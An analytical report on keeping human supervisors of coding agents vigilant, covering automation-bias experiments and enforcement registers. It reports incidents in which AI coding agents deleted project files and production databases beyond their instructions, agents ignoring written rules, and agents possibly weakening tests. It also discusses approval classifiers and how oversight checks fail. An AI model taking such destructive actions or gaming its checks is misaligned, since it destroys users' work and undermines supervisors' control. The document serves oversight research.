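In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to modify only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both attribute this to junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. If a test copy contains a junction to the original project, a command that names only the test copy can delete the original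 files. A supervisor who checked the command against the instruction might therefore have found nothing wrong.

Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports a similar confusion in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data.

A copy that the agent can't reach limits the damage from such mistakes. Cross also describes how, in November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber some pages. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. PocketOS, by contrast, had kept its ordinary backups in the volume that the agent deleted.

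### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the loss, published in 2009. It severely criticised the Nimrod's safety case, a document that should identify an aircraft's hazards and show how its operators deal with them.

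The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books. The result was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the review's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

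In this account, people were careless about the document because they were already confident, whereas the concern about context files is that the document itself makes people too confident. The Nimrod is therefore better evidence for the complacency Bainbridge described, which grows with years of acceptable results, than for the kind a written statement might cause.

Once it existed, the safety case may have added to the confidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the ministry contracted the work out and simply accepted that BAE had completed it. The MIT Energy Initiative says the review found that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. But the review's main counterfactual conclusion was that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This doesn't show that engineers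 would have been more vigilant without a safety case.

The closest parallel is in how people write the rules. A team can write "never delete production data" without working out how the agent might be able to delete it. At PocketOS, a search for every credential the agent could reach might have turned up the domain token. The project's rules didn't require that search, and they didn't remove the agent's access to the token.

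### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often written rules hold, because people don't publish reports of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, which may bias its list, but even a neutral list would not give a failure rate without the number of sessions that caused no damage.

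Written rules could work well even if most incidents on a list involve one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 80,000 sessions with a rule against deletion and 20,000 without one, and that six deletions occur with the rule and four without. The rule is in force in 60% of the incidents, but the deletion rate is 7.5 per 100,000 sessions with it and 20 without it. Publicity could also skew the list toward incidents with a rule, because an agent that breaks a rule and then confesses makes a better story than one that had no rule.

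Several reports of the same incident may not be independent evidence. Much of the coverage of PocketOS goes back to Crane's post, which he wrote before Railway had recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a summary, labelled "AI generated", that lists "significant data loss". Anyone who used that entry to estimate the permanent damage would get it wrong.

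Companies also dispute what caused an incident. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal Amazon documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of outages. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it. It attributes an earlier outage, which followed changes by its coding tool Kiro, to "user error". Who writes the report partly determines whether such cases count as failures of the agent, its supervisor or the surrounding system.

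It is even harder to tell from these reports whether the supervisors would have watched more closely without a rule. For comparison, in Nolan's main case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

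Nolan mentions no written rule in this case, so people can evidently drop their checks without one. If Grigorev's CLAUDE.md had contained a line against deleting production data, the same events would look like complacency caused by a rule. Neither an admission like his nor a survey answer could show whether the rule was to blame.

Incident reports would be somewhat more useful if they gave the date the team added the rule, whether commands needed approval, and how many scripts the supervisor opened in the weeks before and after. But comparing those weeks would still mislead if a recent accident had prompted the rule.

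## Trials of ways to keep supervisors attentive

Jason Lemkin learned to challenge what an agent told him after losing a database. Trainers can teach the same lesson with less harm by letting people practise with automation that fails. Other remedies change how people do the task, what they are held accountable for, or how a warning looks. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on students and online workers. No published trial seems to have compared any of them among professional developers supervising coding agents.

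### Practice with failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the system themselves by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

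The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Half of the students then practised with an aid that caught all ten faults. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure they learned of both. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

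| | Only told that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Judging by the percentages, each group had only about ten people, but the difference on the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance. The difference disappeared by the second missed fault, so people seem to have learned as much from one failure during the test as from the training. The training is still valuable to someone supervising a coding agent, because the first failure may delete the database. It also required almost nothing extra, since both groups practised for the same time.

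However, students who had seen the aid miss faults were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not look harder for missed faults. A developer who has caught an agent making a false statement might therefore question its statements but still not open the scripts it runs. Preparing supervisors for unenforced safeguards would require the practice agent to break a written rule without mentioning it.

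Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how long such a lesson lasts, using the same simulator and 88 students. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had the early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

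Trust fell sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid proved correct again, but checking did not return to its earlier level in the same way. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Those sessions lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would last through a month of uneventful work.

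More checking doesn't guarantee that people take in what they check. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Cymek and colleagues suspected the same problem in students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had inspected them.

### Planted faults during normal work

If the effect of training fades, an employer can keep exposing people to failures on the job, as airports do with baggage screeners. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Managers can see from the results how well screeners detect threats. The inserted pictures also make threats less rare, which should help because people miss rare targets more often.

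The nearest trial in programming is a classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, in which Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 students on an introductory course. Whenever the AI's code passed the hidden tests, software tried to replace it with a similar version that failed them, such as one that counted each negative number twice. Students' next attempt succeeded 90% of the time when a session began with a planted bug, and 51% of the time when it began with one of the AI's own bugs. The planted bugs were probably easier to fix, because they were small changes to code that otherwise worked.

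Students said the exercise made them more careful about verifying code. But the tests showed them when the code was wrong, so they practiced fixing bugs rather than noticing them. About 90% of the AI's responses contained a bug, whereas supervisors struggle because failures are rare. Pădurean and colleagues also had no comparison group that worked without planted bugs.

### One review in fifty

Suppose a company has 100 developers who each review ten changes written by coding agents every week, and it plants a defect in one out of fifty reviews. That makes 20 planted defects in 1,000 reviews a week. After the developer approves or rejects the change, software reveals the defect and removes it.

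After 13 weeks, the company would have results for 260 planted defects. If reviewers caught half, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to track the catch rate for the whole company, but not to judge individual developers. Each developer would see only about ten planted defects a year, and catching five of ten is consistent with a true catch rate from 24% to 76%.

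The company could also use planted defects to test a remedy. If it gave the remedy to a random half of its developers, it would need about 340 planted defects, which would take 17 weeks, for a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. It could test a written rule the same way, by displaying the rule beside a random half of the changes that violate it and comparing how many violations reviewers catch with and without the rule on screen.

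The measured catch rate would depend heavily on which defects the company planted, as it varied between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. Planted defects may also share a recognisable style, especially if one model writes them all, and reviewers could learn to spot that style instead of the danger.

Reviewers might also stop taking real dangers seriously. If one change in 1,000 would really delete production data and all the planted defects imitated that danger, reviewers would see 20 false dangers for every real one. A reviewer who assumed that any such change was a test would be right about 95% of the time. The company would need a rule that reviewers report every such change as if it were real.

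The planted defects can cause damage themselves. If reviewers missed half of them, they would approve about 520 a year. A removal system that failed once in 1,000 times would let a planted defect into the product about once every two years. For approval prompts, it is safer to change only the displayed text, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Even a successful scheme could make people check too much. Suppose again that an inspection takes one minute and catches half of violations. If one change in 1,000 contains a violation that would take 240 minutes to repair, inspecting a change saves 0.12 minutes on average, much less than the minute it takes. If the violation would destroy a 40-hour week of work, inspecting saves 1.2 minutes on average and is just worthwhile. The company should therefore plant defects mainly where a real one could do serious damage, so that reviewers learn to check most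 carefully there.

### Manual work and accountability

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested in 1996 whether people monitor automation better after doing its job themselves. Partway through a flight simulation, they returned the engine-monitoring task to some participants for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, these participants detected significantly more of its failures than those whose task had stayed automated.

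A team could apply this by having developers run some database migrations themselves. That might remind them which scripts reach which database, but they would lose the agent's help during that time. The benefit may also be smaller than in the simulator, because watching gauges by hand is good practice for supervising an automated system that monitors them, whereas writing code and reviewing someone else's are partly different skills.

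Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The students made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

In the inspection model, accountability raises the loss L that the supervisor personally expects from a missed violation. This should help most when a supervisor knows the risk but ignores it because someone else would bear the damage. It won't help someone who doesn't know that a token can delete a database. A company can weaken the effect by rewarding speed, since a developer judged mainly on how many changes they finish has a reason to approve them quickly.

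### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must stop and think before accepting its output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI system helped them but was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time.

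The researchers compared ordinary designs, which showed people the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, with three forcing designs. In the first, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
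|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, without losing the AI's overall benefit. But when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones, but no harder to use.

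De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most in this experiment. In a 2025 experiment, de Jong and colleagues gave participants only part of an explanation to force them to think. Participants engaged when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. This approach may therefore do least for a developer working in an unfamiliar language, who is already likely to defer to the agent.

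Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested how people supervise work closer to a coding agent's. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group first answered questions about what the plan assumed, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

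People who answered only the questions about assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those who answered only the "what if" questions overlooked them most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users could pick the worse one.

In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues may have coded right and wrong answers backwards. The analysis reverses the order of all four groups and makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without. As reported, it appears to show that questions about assumptions made people less accurate than no questions. If the coding is backwards, it favours the questions about assumptions. Until someone resolves this, the trial is weak evidence for or against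 forcing.

A coding agent could use forcing by asking the supervisor which database a command should act on, and only then displaying the address. That question would target the mistake that a rule against deleting production data can't prevent, unlike a general question such as "Have you checked this?"

### Warnings that change their appearance

The brain-imaging result from Anderson and colleagues suggests that varying warnings might reduce approval fatigue, but a stronger brain response doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. A developer may notice a prompt because it looks new and still not know what "python scripts/cleanup.py" does.

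Varying every prompt could also hide useful signals. If prompts for harmless commands change colour at random, the supervisor can no longer rely on a red prompt to mean that a command deletes data. A tool could avoid this by varying only the prompts for dangerous actions, but it would first have to identify those actions.

People may also habituate to forcing questions. De Jong points out that most studies of forcing last a single session, and that people who see the same question repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking.

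### Extra work that people avoid

Forcing supervisors to think takes time as well as effort. If a tool imposed the 30-second wait from the meal experiment on every approval prompt, a developer would wait 25 minutes for every 50 prompts. Restricting the wait to irreversible actions, which were rare in Anthropic's study of autonomy, would greatly reduce the burden.

Companies may reject even small delays. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that drafted a patch from each reviewer's comment. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code, and reviews slowed. Total time in review rose by only 3%, which could have been due to chance, but Meta withdrew the tool after seeing these results. Meta then tested a version that hid the patch until the reviewer opened it. This version resembles the forcing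 design with a button, but Meta used it to reduce reviewers' work.

De Jong expects commercial pressure to work against forcing, because a rival tool can offer the same help without the interruption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forced step may teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text, and that adding such a step without extending deadlines may leave less time for the most serious cases.

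In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. They suggested helpful strategies for the other severe problems they reported with AI in code review, but not for this one. Catalan and colleagues propose adding cognitive forcing to coding agents, but they haven't tested it.

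### Telling people about automation bias

The easiest remedy is to tell people that they tend to rely too much on automation, but the evidence that this works is poor. In the life-support experiment, most students who had only been told that the aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed, and the warning in *Looks Fine to Me* was not enough either. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so warnings may still help a little.

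*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey co-authored both that review and the experiments in which practice with failures reduced errors. The findings are compatible because practice made errors less common but did not eliminate them. A company would still be wrong to treat all training as useless, because experiencing a failure is different from hearing about one.

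Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers must also be able to interpret the output, intervene and override the system. They object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. They propose adding deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and training people to recognise fatigue.

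A paragraph in the manual is the kind of remedy with the weakest evidence, though a provider might use one to try to meet the awareness requirement. Practice with a system that fails has stronger evidence, although the experiments are small and short.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for eight listed categories of high-risk use by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but did not change the human oversight requirement. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

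Ordinary coding agents don't appear to fall under Article 14 even after those dates, because the listed categories cover uses such as hiring, education and policing, but not writing software. An agent could become part of a high-risk system if, for example, a company adapted it to rank job applicants. In *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), Mills explains that a company that repurposes an AI system this way takes on the provider's duties.

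If a developer instead uses a coding agent to write an AI system for hiring, that system has to meet Article 14. The law would then require safeguards to help the recruiters who oversee the system stay attentive, but no similar safeguards for the developer who supervised the agent.

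## Showing supervisors which rules are enforced

Most remedies tested so far try to make people check more often or more carefully. A team can also show supervisors where they still need to check by keeping an enforcement register, a table that lists each rule with whatever enforces it and the date someone last tested that control. A context file doesn't show where checks are needed. As McMillan points out, the file has no built-in confirmation that the agent followed its rules, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

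### A register for one repository

The register below is for an invented company that runs a booking app and uses Claude Code. Its rules cover common subjects. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of instruction sets contain at least one rule, and about half of repositories have a rule about verifying work before declaring it done.

| Rule | What enforces it | What happens on a violation | Last tested | What the supervisor must still watch |
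|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete production data | The agent's database account can't delete rows or drop tables | The database returns an error | Nov 24: passed | Updates that blank rows, other credentials, migrations that run after a merge |
| Never push directly to the main branch | A setting on the site that hosts the code | The site rejects the push | Nov 24: passed | What the agent puts in its pull requests |
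| Ask before installing a package | An "ask" rule for "npm install" | A prompt appears | Nov 24: passed | Whether to trust the package, and packages the agent adds another way |
| Run the tests before finishing | The build server runs them again | The server blocks the merge | Nov 24: passed | Missing tests, and tests the agent has weakened |
| Use camelCase for method names | A linter on the build server | The server blocks the merge | Nov 24: passed | Nothing |
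| Never send customer data to outside services | Unenforced: the sandbox failed its test | The data leaves the company | Nov 24: failed, because an MCP server sent out a test record | Every call to an MCP server |
| Never edit a migration that has already run | Unenforced: nobody has tested the hook | Unknown | Never | Changes to old migration files |
| Ask before changing the design | Unenforced: this needs judgement | Nothing, until someone notices the change | Nov 24: the agent asked in 7 of 10 trial runs | New tables, services and interfaces, in the plan and in the code |

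The last column matters most to a supervisor with limited time. Four of the five rules with a working control have an entry there, because a control rarely covers everything its rule was meant to prevent.

No software can fully check the rule "ask before changing the design", because people disagree about what counts as the design. The team could enforce part of it with a hook that stops the agent from creating a database table without approval. A supervisor would still have to notice other design changes, such as one that makes two parts of the app depend on each other.

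### From written rule to tested limit

A team can start a register like this by sorting its rules according to whether a violation leaves a trace. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coding rules, which concern what the code looks like, from process rules, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action. An agent with the rules in AGENTS.md followed 59% of the coding rules but only 35% of the process rules. The agent therefore more often broke the rules that were harder to check afterwards, although this result comes from only nine tasks with one run each.

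Voria and colleagues also found that process rules leave little evidence. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, actionable instructions in their study, but only 2.9% of those they could check from the changed files.

A team can sometimes replace a rule about process with a check on the result. Nobody can tell from the finished code whether the agent ran the tests, but this matters little if the build server runs them. For other rules, a check on the result comes too late. An empty table is clear evidence of a deletion, but only after the deletion has happened, so a team has to block deletions in advance.

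The next step is to move the rules that could lead to serious or irreversible damage if broken into permissions, hooks or tests. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule overrides an "ask" rule, which overrides an "allow" rule, however specific each one is. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless command that lists files, even if another rule explicitly allows that command. A team that writes its deny rules too broadly may remove them to get work done.

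The default settings also affect which rules need a control. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. A team that wants a person to approve each push has to add a permission rule.

The team should then test each control in a disposable copy of the project, with invented data and credentials that work nowhere else, because the forbidden action will happen if the control fails. A guide to testing instruction files from the software project Plannotator (2026) recommends trying one action that the control should allow and one that it should block. The tester should then inspect what changed instead of trusting the agent's summary.

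An agent that follows its written rules can hide a broken control. If a tester asks it to delete a table and it declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the database account's permissions would have blocked the deletion. To find out, someone should log in with the agent's credentials and attempt the deletion directly. A deny rule works only inside the harness, so the tester has to get the agent to propose the command and then confirm that Claude Code, not the model, refused it.

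A deny rule treats the same command the same way every time, so testers learn more by rewording the command than by repeating it. A model's behaviour varies, so a rule that depends on the model has to be tested many times. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent asks first in 7 of 10 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and an agent that asks in all ten could still fail to ask up to 31% of the time.

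Finally, the team should mark a control as unenforced if it has failed or nobody has tested it. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark that turned 823 mandatory repository rules into checks, similarly counts a rule as inapplicable, not as followed, if the agent's work never triggered it. A month without edits to old migrations doesn't show that the hook works, because the agent may never have tried to edit one.

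### What Claude Code already displays

Claude Code can show whether a context file reached the agent. According to Anthropic, the "/context all" command lists the files loaded at launch, and a line appears in the terminal when a file from a subfolder loads later. A hook can also log which files loaded, when and why. The "/memory" command is easier to misread, because its list includes places for files that don't exist yet.

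A file can also load only partially. In a session with a 200,000-token context window, the agent receives just the beginning of a subfolder's CLAUDE.md if the file is longer than 40,000 characters. The agent can read the rest, but it doesn't do so automatically.

Claude Code's "/permissions" command lists every permission rule and the settings file it comes from, and a separate tab shows the classifier's rules when auto mode is available. Claude Code also warns at startup about a deny rule that names a tool it doesn't recognise, which can catch a typo that would leave the rule useless.

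The status bar shows the current permission mode. Anthropic explains that one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the bar is worth checking after an approval.

These displays show a supervisor which text loaded and which permissions are active, but the supervisor still has to work out which lines of CLAUDE.md are backed by a permission rule. A team could label each rule in the file itself with an HTML comment on its own line, such as "unenforced, last tested November 24". Claude Code removes such comments before it passes the file to the model, so people who open the file would see the labels, but the labels would take up no space in the agent's prompt.

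Companies can also mistake a rule that is always loaded for one that is enforced. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* suggests a centrally managed CLAUDE.md for security policies that must apply to every repository, and says individual settings can't exclude it. But the model can still break those policies, and a session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off doesn't receive the managed file.

### Tools that turn rules into checks

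Writing a check for every rule by hand takes time, so researchers have built tools that generate checks from the rules' text. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes one that extracts each rule from AGENTS.md, has a model write a check for it, and saves the checks in a file that developers can read and edit. Some checks examine code, and others intercept shell commands by putting a wrapper in front of the real program. For design principles that need judgement, the tool only issues a warning. It interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so it treats "use pnpm", which names one package manager, as a ban on three others.

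Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the tool, 88.3% of the agent's final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only AGENTS.md. However, the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its patches, so a faulty check could have missed a violation both times.

Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of the violations that ContextCov reported in the projects' existing code, so about one in six of the sampled reports was a false alarm. The sample doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed, which matters more to a supervisor who plans to stop looking for violations.

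*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules and tests its checks for those rules before using them. A model invents examples that follow a rule, break it or have nothing to do with it, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check handles every example correctly. A clear rule with no reliable check stays as guidance, and an ambiguous rule stays inactive. When the system later lacks the evidence to judge whether the agent followed a rule, it records the result as unknown, not as compliance.

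In a test with six models, agents followed 54.0% of the relevant preferences when given them as plain text and 70.1% when the preferences came with checks. Agents still broke about three in ten of the preferences that had checks, so a rule with a check isn't necessarily enforced.

ZORO, a tool that Ma and colleagues built, attaches rules to the steps of the agent's plan. The agent can't mark a step as complete until it has submitted evidence for each rule that the user has made strict, and the user sees this evidence next to the rule. With ZORO, the agent followed 80% of rules, up from 51%, and 87% of process rules, up from 35%, but it used about four times as many tokens. The agent also supplies the evidence itself, usually after it has acted. Evidence submitted afterward could work well for a rule about updating old records after a database change, but it comes too late to enforce a rule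 against deleting them.

### Faulty checks and stale registers

A team that doesn't test its generated checks will probably trust some that don't work. In Voria and colleagues' sample, 71.3% of the accepted scripts tested the right thing. If each of five checks in a register independently had that chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about 18%.

The harm from a faulty check depends on how much the supervisor caught before. Suppose a supervisor stops looking for deletions because the register lists them as blocked. If the agent attempts as many deletions as before, fewer get through only if the block stops a larger share than the supervisor used to catch. A block that stops half of them would be an improvement if the supervisor had been catching 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, but would make things worse if the supervisor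 had been catching 80%.

People may also come to trust the register without testing the controls in it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code, and supervisors could read the word "passed" in a register the same way. In ZORO's user study, participants enforced 77 rules in their first task but kept only 56 of them for the second. One participant said she would stop enforcing a rule after seeing it pass, as long as she could see a history of when the agent had used it.

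A register can become wrong when a tool's defaults change. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode for users on several plans who hadn't chosen a default. A register entry listing "Claude Code asks before each shell command" as a control would have become false for those users.

A team can reduce this risk by having the build server run the tests every week and fill in the dates. The server could also change an entry to "unenforced" when the last test is more than a month old or the agent's software has changed since. To check the tests, someone could occasionally disable a control in the disposable copy and see whether they detect it, much as an employer can plant faults to test reviewers.

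### Do such displays affect vigilance?

No published trial seems to have measured whether seeing which rules are enforced changes how many violations people catch. The nearest evidence is ZORO's user study, in which 12 experienced programmers each completed two tasks with the tool while thinking aloud. Nine at first doubted that agents would follow their rules, and became more confident after using ZORO. One said that with proof of compliance "you don't have to look inside the codebase and check each output".

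The study had no comparison group and did not count missed violations, and Ma and colleagues treat its results as perceptions rather than measured changes in behaviour. In the separate technical test, the agent still broke a fifth of the rules with the full system running. Checking less could be sensible if the evidence is sound, but Ma and colleagues warn that developers who trust it too much risk false confidence.

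Researchers could test this by adding enforced rules to the recorded-agent experiment outlined earlier and labeling which rules are enforced. If accurate labels help, supervisors should spend less time on actions that software blocks and catch more violations of unenforced rules. Another group could see a rule wrongly labeled as enforced, which would show how many violations supervisors miss when they trust a control that has failed.

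### Replacing human attention or supporting it

Supervisors still have things to watch even when the register is accurate, and people disagree about how much to invest in helping them. Anthropic has moved routine approvals to a classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to treat the needs of human overseers as being as important as the agent's capability. For example, they propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, regularly do some of the work without AI, and never approve work they benefit from.

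Anthropic's best argument is that the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no check at all. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass permission checks. A company can also improve a classifier for all its users at once, while training would have to reach each supervisor separately. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

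Mitchell and colleagues' best reply draws on Bainbridge. If software handles routine decisions, people are left with the rare, difficult ones and get less practice making them. A supervisor who has barely looked at a command for weeks may suddenly have to work out what the agent has been doing and whether its next action is safe. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that no interface can fully solve the fatigue of long sessions or make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. They also warn that if companies train agents on approvals from tired people, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

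Anthropic could answer that routine prompts never trained people well for difficult decisions, since its testers got worse as the prompts accumulated. It could add that the alternatives also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also propose machine checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and they don't defend routine prompts. The two sides differ mainly over what companies owe the people who make the remaining decisions. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case here, because Anthropic's advice to review production changes helps only if the supervisor notices that a change affects production and is alert enough to judge it.

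A team could use software to choose which actions people see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and an "ask" rule sends the supervisor only the 100 commands that name the production database. If nine of the dangerous actions are among those 100, then 9% of what the supervisor sees is dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all the agent's actions. That is far above the 0.83% at which a one-minute inspection was worthwhile in the earlier example. The classifier, or a database account that can't delete anything, would have to stop the tenth.
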